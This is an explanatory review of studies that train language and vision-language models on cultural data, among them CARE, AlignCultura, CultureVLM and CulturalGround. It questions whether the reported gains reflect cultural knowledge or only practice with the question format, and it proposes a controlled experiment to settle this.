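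In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) trained models on people's judgements of answers. They collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and 31,700 answers that native speakers rated from 1 to 10. They trained the models on the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each training question using *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other. They held back 150 questions per culture for testing. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers against a human reference answer, and its scores correlated with those of native speakers at 0.93.

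Guo and colleagues also trained the same models on general preferences, which makes their study more informative than a before-and-after comparison. They used UltraFeedback, which consists of examples translated from English, and HelpSteer3, which contains human judgements of untranslated material. The table gives averages of the reported scores, out of 10, for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

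| Preference training | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 3.84 | 3.46 |
| UltraFeedback | 5.35 | 4.18 | – |
| HelpSteer3 | 5.03 | – | 3.42 |
| CARE | 5.75 | 4.29 | 3.68 |

For Chinese and Japanese culture, general preference data helped little or not at all, so CARE's cultural content probably mattered there. For Arab culture, the translated general data produced about three quarters of CARE's gain.

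Even where CARE did better, the models may have learned a style of answering. For example, the human reference answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't, and that it is most popular in certain regions. A model could learn to give balanced answers without learning anything about tofu, and GPT-4o would score it higher for matching the reference. Consistent with this, Llama's largest gain on Chinese culture was on opinion questions, from 4.2 to 5.9.

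Most of the models trained on CARE improved on BLEnD's short-answer questions, where style cannot help much, and on multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, INCLUDE, except in Arabic. At least part of the gain therefore carried over to new formats. Transfer between cultures was weaker. Llama did worse on Chinese and Arab culture when Guo and colleagues trained it only on examples about foreign cultures than when they included local examples. An equal mix of local and foreign examples worked best.

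Preference training seems to bring out facts a model has already learned more than it adds new ones. After preference training, Mistral's score on Chinese cultural entities, such as foods and places, fell from 3.0 to 2.4. Training on a large amount of text in the language made a much bigger difference, as in the Danish study. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Japanese text scored 5.7 on Japanese culture, compared with 2.6 for the original, and preference training on CARE then raised it only to 6.0. Most people would not get a perfect score either, because native speakers knew only 63% to 74% of the answers without looking them up.

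### What the 18% in AlignCultura compares

In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) report that culturally trained models reduce cultural failures by 18%. They built a set of 1,500 prompts and answers, sorted by UNESCO's classification of cultural activities. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and Llama 3.1 8B kept only those it rated helpful, harmless and honest. The set covers 30 of UNESCO's subdomains, but two categories of festivals account for 51% of the items, and 14 subdomains have five items or fewer, including opera, which has one.

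An answer counts as a failure if it stereotypes people, treats a varied culture as uniform, applies a norm in the wrong setting, or is so cautious that it leaves out the cultural content.

| Model | Type | Answers with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| CulturePark | Cultural training | 36.4% |
| CultureLLM | Cultural training | 41.2% |
| H³Fusion | General alignment training | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Open model | 52.7% |
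| Qwen3-8B | Open model | 54.9% |
| TrinityX | General alignment training | 55.1% |
| MARL-Focal | General alignment training | 57.9% |

The 18% figure is the gap, in percentage points, between CulturePark and Qwen3-8B. According to *Don't Box Me In* (2026), CulturePark is trained on dialogues about culture between simulated speakers. The two models may also differ in many other ways, so the gap does not measure how much cultural training improved either of them. The gap between CulturePark and H³Fusion, the best of the models with general alignment training, is 13 points.

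Kashyap and colleagues also used automated judges to score helpfulness, safety and honesty, and combined the scores into one number. CulturePark scored 49.1, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly below Claude 3 Opus, at 50.3. Gemini and Claude are general models, so a large general model could match the culturally trained ones on this measure.

The benchmark also seems to reward some answers that need little cultural knowledge. One of its questions is whether people should serve alcohol at all family gatherings. The reference answer is that practices vary and that hosts should respect cultural, religious and personal preferences, which a model could say about almost any custom.

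### Photographs from 188 countries

*CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained vision-language models on about 197,000 multiple-choice questions covering 19,682 concepts. GPT-4o extracted the concepts from Wikipedia and wrote the questions. For each concept, the researchers took five pictures from Google Images and kept the first for testing. The test therefore uses new photographs of concepts that are also in the training data.

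LLaVA-1.5 7B improved from 51% to 88% at recognising what a picture shows, from 48% to 91% on cultural knowledge, and from 72% to 96% on what Liu and colleagues call scene reasoning. GPT-4o scored 85%, 91% and 96%. One scene question asks what the face paint and elaborate costume might symbolise in a performance known for its symbolic gestures. The correct answer is the character's social status and role, and the wrong options include the weather in the story. This question tests little reasoning, and a model might well answer it correctly without the picture.

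Liu and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model, each on material from one continent. The table shows how well each copy recognised pictures.

| Trained on | Same continent | Each of the other continents |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 86% | 70–73% |
| Americas | 86% | 73–76% |
| Asia | 89% | 75–76% |
| Europe | 87% | 76–78% |
| Oceania | 84% | 63–65% |

The gains extended to cultures that were absent from training, since every figure is well above the original 51%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to links between cultures, and some concepts are shared across continents. But when a model is trained only on Oceania, much of its improvement elsewhere probably comes from practice with the question format, because a photograph of a Māori meeting house cannot teach it the name of an Ethiopian dish. The extra 9 to 21 points on the continent used for training are better evidence of new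 cultural knowledge.

Cutting the training data to 5% lowered the scores only slightly, which supports the same conclusion. With about ten questions per concept, a random 5% sample would leave out roughly 60% of the concepts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), so many of the tested concepts would have been new to the model. On CVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark written by other researchers, the average improvement was only about 7%.

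### 22 million questions from Wikidata

In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025), Nyandwi, Song and colleagues used a much larger training set, CulturalGround. They took facts about people, places, foods and other entities linked to 42 countries from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions in 39 languages. Other models rewrote the questions and removed mismatched pictures. This produced 22 million open-ended questions. They trained Pangea-7B on 13 million of these and 5 million multiple-choice questions. Pangea-7B had already learned from 6 million examples in 39 languages, some chosen for their cultural content (*Pangea*, 2024).

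The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 60.3. The largest gain, from 66.0 to 81.1, was in recognising named entities, the task that most resembles the training data. Without that benchmark, the average gain was 3.3 points. On CVQA, the score rose from 56.9 to 59.1. Nyandwi and colleagues found a relative improvement of 11.5% on heritage, but only 2.1% on religion and 0.7% on festivals. They acknowledge that Wikidata contains little about social norms and implicit values.

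They also tested 17 languages that were not in CulturalGround. The average gain was 3.3 points, close to the 3.6 points on the whole benchmark, and ranged from 0.4 in Filipino to 11.1 in Scots Gaelic. However, the training data may have covered some of the same cultures in other languages. It lacked Assamese, Gujarati and Bhojpuri, but included Tamil and Telugu, which are also spoken in India. The similar gains may also come from general practice with such questions. Training a version of Pangea on the same number of questions about an unrelated subject, such as engine parts, would help show how much of the gain came from cultural content.

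### Twelve examples and a grammar lesson

Two studies in Arabic suggest that such controls matter. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) trained models on 12 examples from one Arab country and tested them on 13 countries. Gemma 2 9B's multiple-choice score rose by 23 percentage points from 35%, which was barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

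When Almheiri and colleagues instead measured which ending the model considered most likely for each statement, the gain was under one point. On multiple choice, examples from Indonesia and the United States worked at least as well as Arab ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that cultural common sense transfers across regions. But 12 examples about American life contain very little information about Yemen, so a simpler explanation is that Gemma learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

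In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) came closer to a proper control. They trained four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,000 examples from one of several datasets. Two of the datasets were about Arab culture, and the control was a set of questions about Arabic language and grammar. The table shows the average change on 180 multiple-choice questions about Arab culture.

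| Training data | Average change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| ArabCulture | −0.4 points | 1 of 4 |
| Palm, without its proverbs | +0.3 points | 3 of 4 |
| Arabic language and grammar | +2.4 points | 4 of 4 |

Training on the grammar questions helped more than training on the cultural ones. Attia and colleagues suggest that general skill in Arabic may limit these scores more than cultural knowledge does. The evidence is weak, because 2.4 points is about four questions out of 180 and could be chance. The control questions were not free of culture either, because Arabic speakers had written them for Arabic speakers. Cultural training did not reliably help with idioms or proverbs, and training on Palm lowered the proverb scores of the two models built for Arabic by 3 to 4 points. Those two started with the highest scores and may have had less to gain.

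### An experiment that could decide the question

A better experiment would start with three copies of one model. The first would train on writing about customs in Guangzhou, and the second on the same amount of text by the same writers, in the same format, about subjects such as bicycle repair. The third would get no further training. The researchers would keep Guangzhou's funeral customs and everything about Denmark out of all the training text, then give all three models the same tests.

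| Test | Example | What a lead over the bicycle-repair model would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained fact, familiar format | Choose who customarily gives red envelopes to whom | It learned the material |
| Trained fact, new format | Explain the custom without answer options | Its knowledge does not depend on the format |
| New situation | Predict what an aunt will do if she has not heard about her niece's wedding | It can reason with the custom |
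| Custom left out of training | Advise a guest on what to bring to a funeral in Guangzhou | Training drew out related knowledge |
| Culture left out of training | Advise a guest at a Danish birthday party | It pays more attention to cultural context in general |

If the bicycle-repair model improved as much as the cultural one, the improvement would come from practice with the language or the format. A few questions about an office rule would again be a useful check, because if the cultural model also did better on those, its reasoning might have improved in general.

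People from Guangzhou would grade the open answers without knowing which model wrote them. The test would have to be much larger than the Arabic one. Researchers would need about 1,500 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between models that score around 60%, although fewer might be enough if they compared the models question by question. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

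The hardest part would be finding text with no cultural content, since even a bicycle manual from Guangzhou may mention when shops close for New Year. The researchers could count such references in both sets of text and check that the first set has far more. The experiment would then compare training on a large amount of cultural material with training on a small amount, so any lead for the model trained on the first set would slightly understate the effect of the cultural training.
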